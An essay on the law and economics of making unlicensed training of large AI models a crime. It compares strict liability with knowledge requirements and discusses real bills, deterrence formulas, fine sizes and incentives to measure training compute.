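# Strict liability or proof of knowledge for unlicensed AI training: the economics of deterrence

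## The offence and the choice of mental state

Unlicensed AI training is the proposed crime of training an AI model above a certain size without a government's permission, similar to the existing crimes of practising medicine or dealing in firearms without a licence. It appears in bills and model laws, mostly American, and does not seem to be in force in any country.

Anyone who drafts such a crime must decide what a prosecutor has to prove about the accused's state of mind. This is the mental-state requirement, or mens rea. Under strict liability, the prosecutor has to prove only the act. A more demanding rule would require proof that the developer knew the model was too large, or even knew that training it was illegal. Economists who study criminal law treat the choice as one about incentives. It may affect how carefully developers measure their computing, how close to the limit they work,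 and whether they train at home or abroad.

Size here means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers count these in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute threshold is the amount above which a licence or some other duty applies, and 10^26 FLOP is a common choice. A data centre with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second would reach that threshold in about eleven and a half days at full speed, or about a month at 40 per cent of full speed.

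A compute threshold appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate compute before a training run starts, when there is no model to test yet. But the estimate can be wrong, so a developer can exceed the threshold without meaning to.

### One run under four rules

Suppose a laboratory without a licence plans a training run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, under a threshold of 10^26. The engineers add some data, repeat parts of the run after hardware failures, and finish at 1.02 × 10^26, 13 per cent over plan. The offence has three parts: the laboratory trained a model, the run exceeded the threshold, and there was no licence. The laboratory could not deny knowing that it trained a model and had no licence, so the argument is about its knowledge of the total.

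Under strict liability the laboratory is guilty. It makes no difference that the staff checked their arithmetic twice, or that the error lay in a supplier's software, though a judge might take either into account in sentencing. (The term varies between countries. In Canada a "strict liability" offence leaves the accused free to prove that it took all reasonable care, and lawyers there call the version without that defence "absolute liability". The American sense, with no such defence, is the one meant here.)

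Recklessness requires that the accused was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. The standard American wording comes from the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, which adds that ignoring the risk must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. If an engineer had warned the head of training in writing that the run had a one-in-three chance of exceeding the licensing threshold, and the head of training had ignored the warning, a prosecutor would have a good case. If the staff had honestly believed their forecast was accurate within 5 per cent, there would be no case, even if any competent outsider would have disagreed. Failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed is negligence, a lower standard.

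Knowledge means that the accused was practically certain of the relevant fact, here that the run was over the threshold. Nobody knew this on the day of the launch, since the planned total was 0.9 × 10^26. But the data centre just described, working at 40 per cent of full speed, would take nearly three days to get from there to the threshold, and a member of staff who saw the counter pass the threshold and let the run continue would have known from that moment. The case would therefore depend on whether there was a counter and whether anyone looked at it. A laboratory can't necessarily escape liability by choosing not to look, because under the Model Penal Code awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge unless the accused actually believed the opposite, and American courts treat deliberate avoidance of a fact in much the same way. Someone who never thought to check has a stronger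 defence.

Willfulness usually means that the accused also knew the conduct was unlawful. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the leading American case, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had dealt in firearms without a federal licence, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew of the licence requirement. It was enough that he knew he was breaking the law in some way. Suppose the laboratory's managers had seen the figure of 1.02 × 10^26, but their lawyers had told them that repeated stretches did not count towards the total. If the managers believed that advice, they would have known the figure but not acted willfully.

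These rules require different evidence. For strict liability, a reading of the total is enough. A recklessness case needs the internal forecasts and any warnings that came with them. To prove knowledge, an investigator must show who saw the counter and when. Proof of willfulness can depend on a memo from counsel, which the laboratory may be entitled to withhold.

Courts may require proof of knowledge even when a statute names no mental state. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered such a statute, which banned unregistered machine guns. The Court required proof that the owner knew the rifle had the features that made it a machine gun, partly because a penalty of up to ten years seemed too harsh for an innocent mistake. An American judge would probably interpret an AI training offence the same way if it named no mental state and carried a long prison term. A legislature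 that wanted strict liability would be wise to state it explicitly and keep the prison term short.

### What the actual proposals would punish

Under the leading proposals, no one would go to prison for an honest overrun. Most of them combine prison for knowing or willful conduct with fines that require no proof of any mental state.

The clearest example is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December. It covers models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations, can be used by people in the United States, and are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. A new office in the Department of Commerce could review a model before release and prohibit its deployment. Anyone who "knowingly deployed" a prohibited model would face up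 to ten years in prison. Knowledge would rarely be hard to prove, because the office has to notify the developer of a prohibition. Because the offence is deploying a model rather than training one, the laboratory that overran to 1.02 × 10^26 operations would not have committed it.

It could still be fined up to $1 million a day, because the same bill sets that penalty for failing to comply with any of its provisions and the penalty clause specifies no mental state. Several duties, including cybersecurity standards and reports to the office, apply as soon as a developer's model is over the threshold. A laboratory that wrongly believed itself to be at 0.95 × 10^26 would skip these duties in good faith and still incur the daily fine. Under this bill, then, the measurement problem affects only civil liability. The bill is defunct, according to the entry for the act (2024) in AGORA, a database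 of AI laws and proposals.

A later Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, goes further. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket, and it bars deployment by anyone who has not met its disclosure duties. The penalty clause, in the text that Congress.wiki reproduces, sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation, whereas the 2024 bill set a maximum. Again, the clause does not mention what the violator knew.

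The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, came closer to a true licensing crime. Its *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a draft statute with permits for advanced systems, hardware monitoring, and both civil and criminal liability. The felonies in the draft are mostly for knowing violations, and acting without a permit is a misdemeanor. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, justified the scheme by arguing that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk fully. This argument supports regulation in general but does not show which mental state would best correct those incentives.

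Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 is about China and has no compute threshold, but it shows how the required mental state can vary within a single text. Under the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), people who "willfully" import AI technology from China or export it there could go to prison for up to 20 years, as TechInformed (2025) reported. For research and development in China or with Chinese institutions, the standard is "intentionally", and the penalties are fines of up to $100 million for an organisation and $1 million for an individual, along with the loss of federal contracts and grants. For investment in certain Chinese companies, the standard is "knowingly", but the penalties come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main American sanctions statute, which reserves prison, again up to 20 years,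 for willful violations. Civil penalties for forbidden imports and exports require no mental state. It is unclear whether the research clause covers a scientist who intends to work with a colleague but does not know that the colleague's employer counts as an "entity of concern", so a court would have to decide.

New York's bill A3356, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act*, is the most elaborate of the group and the least tidy. It classifies systems by function and sets no compute threshold, so a training run of any size could fall inside or outside it. The bill requires a licence to operate a "high-risk" system or to develop an autonomous weapon. Operating a high-risk system without a licence is not in itself a crime, but it falls under a general civil penalty that requires no proof of mental state and is capped at the violator's gain or the damage done, whichever is greater.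 Punitive fines become available if the creators knew that their system would more likely than not count as high-risk and willfully failed to register it.

The crimes in A3356 concern other conduct. An employee who willfully lets high-risk source code spread beyond control commits a felony, and one who does so negligently commits a misdemeanor, though an exemption for people with no "explicit or implicit knowledge" of the risk removes much of the negligence rule's reach. Knowingly operating a prohibited system, such as one that uses subliminal techniques to harm people, is also a felony. Once the state has sent a demand to stop, the law presumes that the organisation's officers and directors know about the prohibited system unless they prove otherwise. A similar presumption could be useful in a compute law. If a regulator had written to warn the laboratory that a run was close to the threshold,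 the laboratory would find it hard to plead ignorance later.

One clause of A3356 reads like a strict-liability crime. Each licensed operator must set up an outside ethics and risk board, and a board member who makes a false statement or misrepresents a system's risks is guilty of a misdemeanor, punishable by up to six months in jail. The clause does not require that the member knew the statement was false, although a neighbouring clause about false statements in licence applications does require knowledge.

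The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 has the heaviest penalties, but it has not become law. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily halt work on other advanced systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the full text is public and that the pause covers systems trained using 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell such systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described this later stage as federal approval before deployment and gave the maximum sentence as 20 years "in some cases".

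The mental state a prosecutor would have to prove is less clear. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, doesn't specify one. It would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause and the prohibitions, with prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty", which ordinarily means forced dissolution, for companies. An attempt in American criminal law normally requires intent, so the wording suggests a deliberate offender, but it leaves open how the law would treat someone who completes a forbidden run by mistake. Sanders and Casar compare the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison weighs against strict liability, since the Atomic Energy Act punishes operating an unlicensed reactor only when it is willful.

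The lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP also matters, because no developer could plausibly mistake a run of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, nine times that size, for one below it. The mental-state requirement has most effect on runs whose planned size is within measurement error of the threshold, and the number of such runs depends on where legislators set it.

Outside the United States, the criminal version is still only a campaign proposal. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some British lawmakers want to ban superintelligence, and that the campaign group ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It does not require a licence, however, and the sanction is an administrative fine, which the Commission may impose for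 intentional or negligent breaches.

### Who argues for which rule

On 9 May 2025, US President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which describes strict-liability offences as "generally disfavored". It directs agencies to consider civil enforcement for such offences and to list the regulations they can enforce with criminal penalties, along with the mental state each one requires. According to the order, federal regulations have become so numerous that people can commit crimes without knowing it.

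The order binds agencies but does not limit the crimes Congress can create. It would affect an AI licensing law mainly if an agency wrote the details, such as the threshold or which computations count towards it. It also exempts the enforcement of national security and defence laws, and national security is the stated purpose of several of the AI bills.

The argument for strict liability is older, and its classic American statement is *United States v. Balint* (1922). The defendants had sold opium and coca products without the official order form, and they objected that they were not accused of knowing the drugs were covered. The Supreme Court rejected the objection because, in its view, Congress had meant to make a seller find out "at his peril" whether a product fell under the law. Applied to compute, the argument is that strict liability makes firms measure their use. A laboratory that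 is liable for the true total, whatever it believed, has a reason to pay for an accurate counter. If it is liable only for what it knew, it has less reason to do so and may even be better off with an inaccurate one.

The opposing claim, that strict liability deters lawful work, also has support from the Supreme Court. *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) was a criminal antitrust case against plasterboard makers who had exchanged price information. Such exchanges can help or harm competition, and the Court refused to base guilt on the effect alone. It feared that businesspeople would otherwise avoid useful conduct close to the legal limit. Under strict liability, an AI developer near the limit might likewise cut a planned run from 0.9 to 0.6 × 10^26, or drop it, even though the original plan was legal.

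Gupta and Reddie (2025) make a broader version of the complaint in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warning that Hawley's bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the country's technical lead. But Hawley's research offence already requires intention. If it would still discourage research, the likely cause is the breadth of what it forbids or the size of the fines, and a more demanding mental-state requirement would do little to help. The same doubt applies to any forecast that strict liability would frighten off AI researchers, because any rule with a 20-year sentence would cause some of that fear.

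*Balint* and *Gypsum* contain predictions about behaviour, and the judges had no data on either. The predictions are compatible, since a laboratory facing strict liability could both buy a better counter and shrink its run. Which response dominates should depend on the cost of accuracy relative to the value of the last tenth of the permitted compute. If a developer can cheaply reduce its error to 1 per cent, it can plan for 0.98 × 10^26 and lose almost nothing. If the error stays at 20 per cent whatever it spends, strict liability leads to little extra care, and the developer avoids liability by giving up research.

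## Penalties, detection and the limits of fines

A laboratory has no reason to buy a better counter or shrink its run unless the punishment is large enough. How large it must be depends on what the offence is worth and how likely conviction is. The standard formula comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974), which assumes that people choose crimes much as they choose jobs or purchases, by comparing what they expect to gain and lose. Jeremy Bentham had reasoned similarly in 1789, but economists then wrote almost nothing on the subject until Becker, as Polinsky and Shavell noted in *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998).

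### The deterrence condition

Suppose an unlicensed run is worth g to its developer, prosecutors secure a conviction with probability p, and the fine is f. The developer ends up with g if it escapes and g − f if it does not. On average it can expect

(1 − p) × g + p × (g − f) = g − pf.

Offending pays as long as g is larger than pf. To deter the run, the expected penalty pf has to exceed the gain, so the fine has to exceed g/p. For a run worth $2 billion and a 50 per cent chance of conviction, that means a fine above $4 billion. At a 10 per cent chance it means more than $20 billion. (Becker wrote the condition in terms of utility, which allows for people who dislike risk. The version here is for a developer that cares only about the average.)

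The gain from an offence is what it adds to the offender's best legal alternative. The laboratory that overran to 1.02 × 10^26 operations could have stopped at the threshold and kept a slightly weaker model. If the extra training was worth $20 million, then at the same 50 per cent chance of conviction, a fine above $40 million would have made stopping the better choice. A company that cannot get a licence and wants to train at ten times the threshold may give up the whole $2 billion by obeying. A fine that is a minor expense for this company can therefore deter a laboratory working close to the threshold.

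In the standard economic model, the right fine is the harm divided by the probability of conviction. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the state detects a quarter of offenders, Polinsky and Shavell calculate a fine of $4,000, so that offenders pay for the harm on average. Anyone who gains more than $1,000 will still offend, and the model counts that as a good result. Some writers give illegal gains no weight, as Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), and on that view penalties should be higher. A licensing law seems closer to this stricter view, because its purpose is to let an agency, not the developer, weigh the benefits of a training run against the danger. Legislators who want that will want to deter every unlicensed run, however profitable, which requires a fine based on the developer's gain.

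### High fines and few inspectors

Becker added up three costs of crime: the net damage from the offences, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Fines cost society close to nothing as a punishment, because the state receives what the offender loses. But police, inspectors and courts use up resources, so a government can save money by catching fewer people and fining them more. Polinsky and Shavell give an example in which the fine rises from $4,000 to $10,000 and the chance of detection falls from 25 to 10 per cent. The expected fine is still $1,000, so offenders behave as before and the state spends less on enforcement.

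By the same reasoning, a government could replace a 50 per cent chance of a $4 billion fine with a 5 per cent chance of a $40 billion fine. The formula allows the fine to keep rising as its probability falls, until it equals everything the offender owns. Wilde, in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, called this a conundrum for the whole literature because it implies the highest possible penalty for every harmful, deterrable crime.

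Becker did not recommend going that far in every case. He thought the evidence on major American felonies showed that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. If so, a government that halves the chance of conviction and doubles the penalty will get more crime. He also noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is very high. A jury might well acquit a laboratory if a conviction would bankrupt it over a 2 per cent overrun.

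### Developers that cannot pay

A fine cannot take more than the offender has. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, described a person with $5,000 who would gain $100 from an offence and has a 1 per cent chance of punishment. Even a $5,000 fine gives an expected penalty of only $50, so no fine can deter this person. Lawyers call someone too poor to pay "judgment-proof".

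An AI start-up could be in the same position. Suppose it has $300 million, rents its computing power, and hopes to produce a model worth $2 billion. If the chance of conviction is 50 per cent, its expected penalty cannot exceed $150 million, whether the statutory fine is $4 billion or $40 billion. A richer company might put itself in this position by having a thinly funded subsidiary do the training.

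Deterrence also depends on whether the developer can use earnings from the AI model to pay the fine. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) assume that the gain can't be used this way, but a model that has been on sale for a year before the trial may have earned a good deal. A court could also order the developer to delthe model. If the developer had to delete it before it earned anything, the developer would lose the whole $2 billion gain, and the cash fine needed for deterrence would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion, which is still far more than the start-up could pay.

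The problem would be worse if developers paid only for harm that occurred. Suppose a training run has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. No developer could pay $1 trillion, but the expected harm is $1 billion, and a large developer could pay a fine of that size, or $2 billion to offset a 50 per cent chance of escaping punishment. Shavell argues that, for dangerous acts in general, offenders need far smaller assets for the threat to work if the state punishes the act without waiting for harm. This is one economic reason to regulate training directly.

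### Fines that are too small for the largest developers

For the largest developers, by contrast, legislators have capped or fixed fines at levels that are small relative to the companies' size. The 2024 Senate bill would have allowed fines of up to $1 million a day. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not license training, but it is a recent example of the fines a legislature has been willing to enact. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The AI developer Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026).

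The table applies each fine to the run worth $2 billion, with a 50 per cent chance of conviction.

| Fine | Total | Expected penalty | Share of the $2 billion gain | Time Anthropic takes to earn the total in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act maximum, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | 0.025% | 8 minutes |
| $1 million a day for a 100-day run | $100 million | $50 million | 2.5% | 13 hours |
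| Fine equal to the gain | $2 billion | $1 billion | 50% | 11 days |
| Fine at which the run breaks even | $4 billion | $2 billion | 100% | 22 days |

Even if conviction were certain, the daily fine would not deter, since $100 million is only 5 per cent of the gain. To deter, the fine would have to be $40 million a day, or run at $1 million a day for almost eleven years. S. 2938, the 2025 Senate bill, would allow $40 million a day, since its $1 million a day is a minimum.

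New York's licensing bill A3356 has two ceilings for fines, the offender's gain and the damage done. A fine equal to the gain barely deters if conviction is certain, and doesn't deter if it isn't. Shavell gives the example of a court that estimates a gain of $1,000 at $950, which leaves the offender $50 ahead. A new AI model would be much harder to value than most other gains, so a court would do well to come within 5 per cent. The damage ceiling may not help, since a dangerous training run may do no damage.

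Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a company can pay. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, according to Fortune, so a $4 billion fine would have come out of its capital. Still, investors have supplied far larger sums, so a fine of that size could be collected. The obstacle to imposing such fines on these companies is the statute, which legislators can change.

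Bentham thought fines should depend on the offender's fortune. Becker disagreed, because in his model the fine depends on the harm and the cost of enforcement. In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) compared a richer and a poorer group and found that the best fine is higher for the richer one. That result would make it hard to justify a statute that sets one fixed sum for all developers, unless the sum were a very high ceiling on fines.

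### Mistaken beliefs about detection

Developers respond to what they believe the chance of conviction is. Enforcement agencies seldom publish the actual chance, and Shavell notes that people often misjudge small probabilities, either overestimating or ignoring them. *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed about the Probability of Apprehension* (Bebchuk and Kaplow, 1992) treats such errors as a reason to keep penalties below the maximum.

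Errors in estimating the chance of a fine matter more when the chance is small and the fine is large. If the true chance is 50 per cent and the fine is $4 billion, a developer whose estimate is five percentage points too low expects to lose $1.8 billion, and one whose estimate is five points too high expects to lose $2.2 billion. Under Becker's cheaper policy, a 5 per cent chance of a $40 billion fine, the same errors lead the first developer to expect no fine and the second to expect to lose $4 billion. The first then trains without a licence, and the second may give up a run that would have stayed below the licensing threshold.

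The objection assumes that the errors stay the same size as the probability falls. If developers always misjudge the odds by a tenth of their true value, they will expect to lose $1.8 billion or $2.2 billion under either policy, and the objection fails. Large errors seem more likely for a new offence, because without a record of prosecutions nobody would have much basis for telling a 5 per cent chance from a 1 per cent chance.

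### When prison is worth its cost

Prison can deter people who have no money left to lose, but it is expensive. If a sentence is as bad for the prisoner as losing $1,000, and the state spends $500 on the prison, society is $1,500 worse off. A $1,000 fine would only transfer money from the offender to the state. Economists therefore recommend that the state raise fines to the most an offender can pay before it uses prison. In one of Shavell's examples, a person with $30,000 in assets faces a $20,000 fine and two years in prison. Raising the fine to $30,000 and cutting the sentence to one year might deter just as well, and would save the state the cost of a year's imprisonment.

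Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, worked out when fines are not enough. An offender may have few assets, and a low chance of conviction or a large private gain can raise the fine needed above what the offender can pay. Even then, prison is worth its cost only if the harm is large. Murder and robbery usually meet these conditions, unlike most breaches of commercial regulations.

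Unlicensed training meets some of these conditions. The private gain may run into billions, and supporters of licensing believe the harm could be catastrophic. Developers' assets vary widely, and the chance of detection has to be judged on later evidence. The case for prison is strongest when a developer with little money trains a model in secret. It is much weaker when a company with billions in revenue trains one in a data centre that regulators can inspect, because a larger fine could deter the company at less cost. On this theory, a bill that combines a 20-year sentence with a fine worth a few hours of revenue resorts to prison before making full use of fines.

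In Shavell's basic model, however, one person makes the decision, takes the gain and bears the punishment. In a company, shareholders pay the fine, while a manager who may own little of the firm serves the prison sentence. The threat of prison might influence that manager when a fine on the company would not, depending on how the firm rewards and disciplines its staff.

### Punishing people who could not have known

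The cost of prison also gives economists a reason to care about the offender's state of mind. In *The Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, Shavell (1987) imagines someone who gains 200 from an act that causes 1,000 of harm, when the worst available punishment is equivalent to losing 100. The threat won't prevent the act, and carrying out the punishment will only add to the loss, so it is better not to punish. (Shavell sets aside the separate case for locking up people who would otherwise do more harm.) The paper concludes that a state should rarely impose punishments such as prison, and that courts with perfect information would never need to, because everyone who could be deterred would be.

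The argument about people whom no threat can deter extends easily to people who could not have known they were committing an offence. Suppose a fault in a supplier's software makes the counter read 10 per cent too low, and no reasonable test would have revealed it. Imprisoning an engineer who relied on that counter would cost as much as imprisoning a deliberate offender, but the threat of prison could not have made the engineer correct the reading.

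Intent is also indirect evidence of facts that a court cannot observe. Shavell points out that people who intend a result make it more likely, usually gain more from it, and try harder to avoid getting caught. These are all reasons for a heavier penalty. A laboratory that knows it is over the threshold can split the run among several cloud accounts or alter its logs, whereas one that made an honest mistake will probably leave accurate records for an inspector to find.

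But punishing a laboratory that could have measured its compute and did not bother is not a waste, because the threat of punishment could have made it install a counter. Shavell's argument is for excusing people who could not have done better. Many people who lack knowledge could have done better, so the argument does not support a rule that prosecutors must always prove knowledge.

The argument comes closer to supporting a negligence rule. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell compare strict liability with a fault-based rule, which punishes only those who fall below a standard of conduct. They find the fault-based rule better when the punishment is prison, because people who meet the standard are not imprisoned. Applied to AI training, this rule would spare the laboratory with the undetectable software fault and punish the one with no counter. Polinsky and Shavell describe strict liability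 as unusual for offences that carry prison, but give the example of a bar that serves alcohol to minors. That case resembles AI training because a bartender can ask for identification, much as a laboratory can check its compute.

A fault-based rule requires a court to decide how much measurement was enough, and courts may do this badly. Shavell considers a state that cannot distinguish between offenders whom a moderate sentence would deter and those whom no sentence would deter, so it must threaten both groups with the same punishment. The threat is worthwhile if the deterrable group is large enough, even though some of the others will be imprisoned without having been deterred. He accepts strict criminal liability on similar grounds, where courts find it very hard to distinguish desirable acts from undesirable ones. The case for strict liability in AI training would be strongest if most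 overruns came from carelessness that judges could not recognise. If engineers can readily tell a careful measurement from a careless one, a court can hear their evidence, and the case for strict liability is weak.

Fining a blameless laboratory wastes few resources, because the money goes to the state and society bears little cost beyond the legal proceedings. Becker suggested that this may explain why economists who write about pollution and similar harms almost never mention intent, while lawyers who write about crime always do. This is also consistent with the American bills, most of which require proof of a mental state only for prison.

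Large strict-liability fines can also over-deter. Suppose legislators set a fine of $4 billion because they expect to convict half of all offenders. If a laboratory that exceeded the licensing limit by accident reports itself or keeps complete records, its chance of conviction may be close to 100 per cent. Its expected penalty is then about $4 billion, twice what the legislators intended. Shavell warns that under strict liability a penalty greater than the harm discourages worthwhile acts. Here that effect would be strongest for the developers with the best records. A lower fine for those who did not know they were breaking the rule would reduce this over-deterrence.

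### Refusing to apply

Penalties can also affect how serious an offence people commit. If kidnapping and murder carry the same sentence, a kidnapper has less reason to spare the victim. Economists call the effect of a heavier penalty in steering people towards a less harmful act marginal deterrence. Another objection to the highest possible penalty for every crime is that it removes this effect.

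A penalty should give a laboratory that discovers it is at 1.02 × 10^26 operations a reason to stop before it reaches 2 × 10^26. A flat penalty for crossing the threshold gives it no such reason. A daily fine does, but it rises with time rather than compute, so a developer with ten times as much hardware could finish the same run in a tenth of the time and pay a tenth of the fine. A fine that rose with the excess compute would work better, though Shavell notes that the lowest penalties on any such scale may have to be too low to deter small offences.

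The laboratory should also have a reason to report the overrun. Shavell proposes a discount for offenders who confess. If an offender has a 50 per cent chance of a $100 fine, the expected fine is $50, so the state can charge $49.99 to anyone who confesses. Confessing is then cheaper, the state saves the cost of an investigation, and the threat to would-be offenders is almost as strong as before. In practice the discount would have to be larger than a cent, especially for a laboratory that also feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

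The Center for AI Policy's April 2024 model law shows how a scale of penalties can go wrong. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a section-by-section commentary on the draft, reports that training a system after the agency has refused a permit is a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without a permit is a misdemeanor punishable by six months to a year. The commentary objects to the incentives these penalties create.

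Managers who intend to train regardless of the agency's decision may face a greater threat of prison if they apply for a license. If they never apply, they face at most a year in prison. If they apply and are refused, they face at least ten years. Assuming the chance of conviction is the same either way, applying is the more dangerous choice when the chance of refusal is above one in ten. With the longest felony sentence and the shortest misdemeanor sentence, that threshold falls to one in fifty. Applicants would also give the agency details of the planned run, including its compute budget and schedule, which would make a conviction after refusal more likely.

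Even a developer that would obey a refusal has a reason not to apply for a license. If the run is worth $2 billion and the chance of refusal is 10 per cent, applying has an expected cost of $200 million, not counting fees and a review of up to 60 days. For applying to be the better choice at a 50 per cent chance of conviction, the misdemeanor penalty would have to be as bad as a $400 million loss. Refusals might not be rare, because the draft lets the agency score applicants on matters such as reputation.

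Other parts of the draft reduce the problem. Hardware monitoring would make it harder to hide a training run, and ignoring an emergency order is a felony, so a developer that kept training in defiance of one would no longer face only the lighter offence. But the draft has the same gap elsewhere. Knowingly making a false statement in an application is a felony, while deliberately lowering a model's test scores to avoid scrutiny is only a misdemeanor, so a dishonest developer would do better to cheat on the tests and avoid having to apply.

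The lighter penalty for not applying makes sense for a developer that did not realise its system needed a permit, but little sense for one that knew. A legislature could distinguish the two cases by keeping the misdemeanor for unknowing violations and making a knowing failure to apply a felony, with the same sentence as training after a refusal. Developers that knew they needed a permit would then gain nothing by staying silent. But the difference between one year and ten would depend entirely on what the developer knew, which would give some developers a reason not to find out whether they needed a permit.

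## How the mental-state rule changes the incentive to measure

A developer can usually find out more precisely how large its training run will be by spending more on measurement. Some legal scholars worry that strict liability makes people investigate too much, while others worry that requiring proof of knowledge makes them investigate too little. Both effects can occur at the same AI lab.

### What a measurement is worth

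Suppose an unlicensed laboratory plans a training run at 90 per cent of the compute threshold, and its forecast of the run's total compute has a standard error of 15 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the run has about a 23 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold. The run is worth $50 million to the laboratory, the fine is $500 million, and an overrun has a 50 per cent chance of leading to detection and conviction.

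Under strict liability the expected penalty is 0.23 × 0.5 × $500 million, or about $57 million. This is more than the $50 million the run is worth, so a laboratory that cannot improve its forecast will cancel. With a perfect forecast before launch, it would run in the 77 per cent of cases where the total came out below the threshold and cancel in the rest. It would therefore pay up to 0.77 × $50 million, or about $38.5 million, for the forecast.

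Under a knowledge rule, the laboratory is not liable as long as it does not measure, because someone who sees a 23 per cent chance of an overrun is far from practically certain of one. It therefore goes ahead with the run and gains $50 million. With a perfect forecast, it would have to cancel 23 per cent of the time and would lose about $11.5 million on average, so it would turn the forecast down even if it were free.

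The table compares this laboratory with one that has the same plan but a standard error of 5 per cent.

| | 15% error | 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exceeding the threshold | 23% | 1.3% |
| Expected penalty under strict liability | $57 million | $3.3 million |
| Choice without measuring, strict liability | Cancel | Run |
| Value of a perfect forecast, strict liability | $38.5 million | $2.6 million |
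| Choice without measuring, knowledge rule | Run | Run |
| Value of a perfect forecast, knowledge rule | −$11.5 million | −$0.7 million |

The laboratory with the smaller error goes ahead with training under either rule and gains little from measuring further. For these two plans, the choice of rule matters a great deal when the error exceeds the gap between the plan and the threshold, and very little when the error is half that gap.

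In the example, the laboratory must choose between the whole run and nothing. In practice, it could trim the run after a bad forecast. If trimming cost $2 million, a perfect forecast would leave the laboratory only about $0.5 million worse off on average under the knowledge rule, and many laboratories would measure anyway for ordinary business reasons. A laboratory gains much from ignorance only when it cannot easily adjust its plans, for instance because it discovers the problem when the model is nearly finished and stopping early would ruin the model.

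### Why ignorance can pay

Hamdani (2007), in *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance*, gave as a reason for strict liability that a mental-state requirement assures genuinely ignorant people that they can go ahead without punishment. This reason is closer to the one in *Balint* than lawyers' usual defense, which is that strict liability spares prosecutors from proving what the accused was thinking.

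Hamdani added that ignorance often harms the offender too. If an accurate forecast also saved the laboratory $12 million, say by exposing wasted machine time, the laboratory would buy it even under a knowledge rule. He therefore expects strict liability to be most useful for the parts of an offence where ignorance does the offender almost no harm. One of his examples is the sale of alcohol to minors, because a bar has no commercial reason to learn a customer's age and may lose a sale if it asks.

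AI developers pay for the machines they use, so they have good commercial reasons to know roughly how much compute they use. They have much less reason to care whether the legal total is 0.97 or 1.03 × 10^26, especially if the answer depends on how a statute treats repeated stretches of training. Hamdani's argument is therefore strongest when compliance depends on measuring compute to within a few per cent. It has little force for a run at ten times the threshold, because the developer could hardly avoid knowing that the run was over the limit.

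The argument also assumes that the developer measures before it decides. A record made during or after the run may only help the prosecution. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, found a similar problem with product safety. A seller that is strictly liable for harm nobody could have foreseen has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can fix or withdraw a bad product before the public notices. But it also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result.

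If an exact log made conviction for an overrun certain, the expected penalty under strict liability for the laboratory with the 5 per cent error would rise by $3.3 million, giving it an equal incentive not to keep the log. A legislature could address this by requiring the log and setting a separate penalty for not keeping one.

Whether strict liability makes real offenders take more care is an empirical question. Serota (2023) argues in *Strict Liability Abolition* that the available evidence does not support the assumption that removing mental-state requirements from criminal statutes reduces crime.

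### Too much care

The law professor Jeffrey Parker had set out the opposite worry in his 1993 article *The Economics of Mens Rea*. In *Developing Consensus Solutions to Overcriminalization Problems* (2011), he restated its main point, that criminal law does more damage as penalties rise and as mental-state requirements weaken. He counts as damage both the excessive punishment of offenders and the loss to society when people who never offend spend more on compliance than the harm it prevents.

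Suppose an overrun would cause society a net harm of $20 million. A perfect forecast would prevent that harm 23 per cent of the time, so it is worth $4.6 million to society. Under strict liability, the laboratory would pay up to $38.5 million for the forecast. If the only available forecast cost $30 million, the laboratory would buy it, and society would lose about $25 million on the purchase. If the forecast cost $40 million, the laboratory would drop the run, even though the run would probably have been lawful.

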